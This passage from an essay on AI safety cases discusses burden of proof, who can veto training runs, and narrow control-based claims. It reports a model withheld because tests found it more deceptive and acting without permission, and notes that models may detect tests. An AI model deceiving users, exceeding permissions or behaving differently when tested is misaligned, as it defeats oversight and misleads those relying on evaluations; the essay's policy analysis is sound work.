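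Buhl and colleagues see the speed of change in AI as a reason to use safety cases. They argue that nobody can write detailed rules that will still make sense in two years, whereas a developer can fit a safety case to whatever model it has built. The developer also carries the burden of proof, since the model counts as unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are at an early stage and that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more capable models.

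On format, the argument for flexibility is stronger. Parliament could require a second mine shaft because everybody understood how the miners at the Northumberland colliery had died, and no comparable rule exists for a model that deceives its users. But flexibility helps only if somebody can reject a bad argument. Britain's offshore regulator can, because an operator needs its acceptance before starting work. At OpenAI, the company's own leaders hold the veto over training runs.

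Developers sometimes decide against releasing a model because of test results. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Bad results are usually more informative than good ones, because a model that detects a test is unlikely to behave worse in it than in normal use.

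Developers can also make narrower claims, as the factory did with its assistant. For example, a developer could claim that a model can train for another month, with no internet access and under specified controls, without harming anyone outside the company. Outside reviewers can test those controls before the month begins, whereas current evidence cannot support the broader claim that the model is safe.
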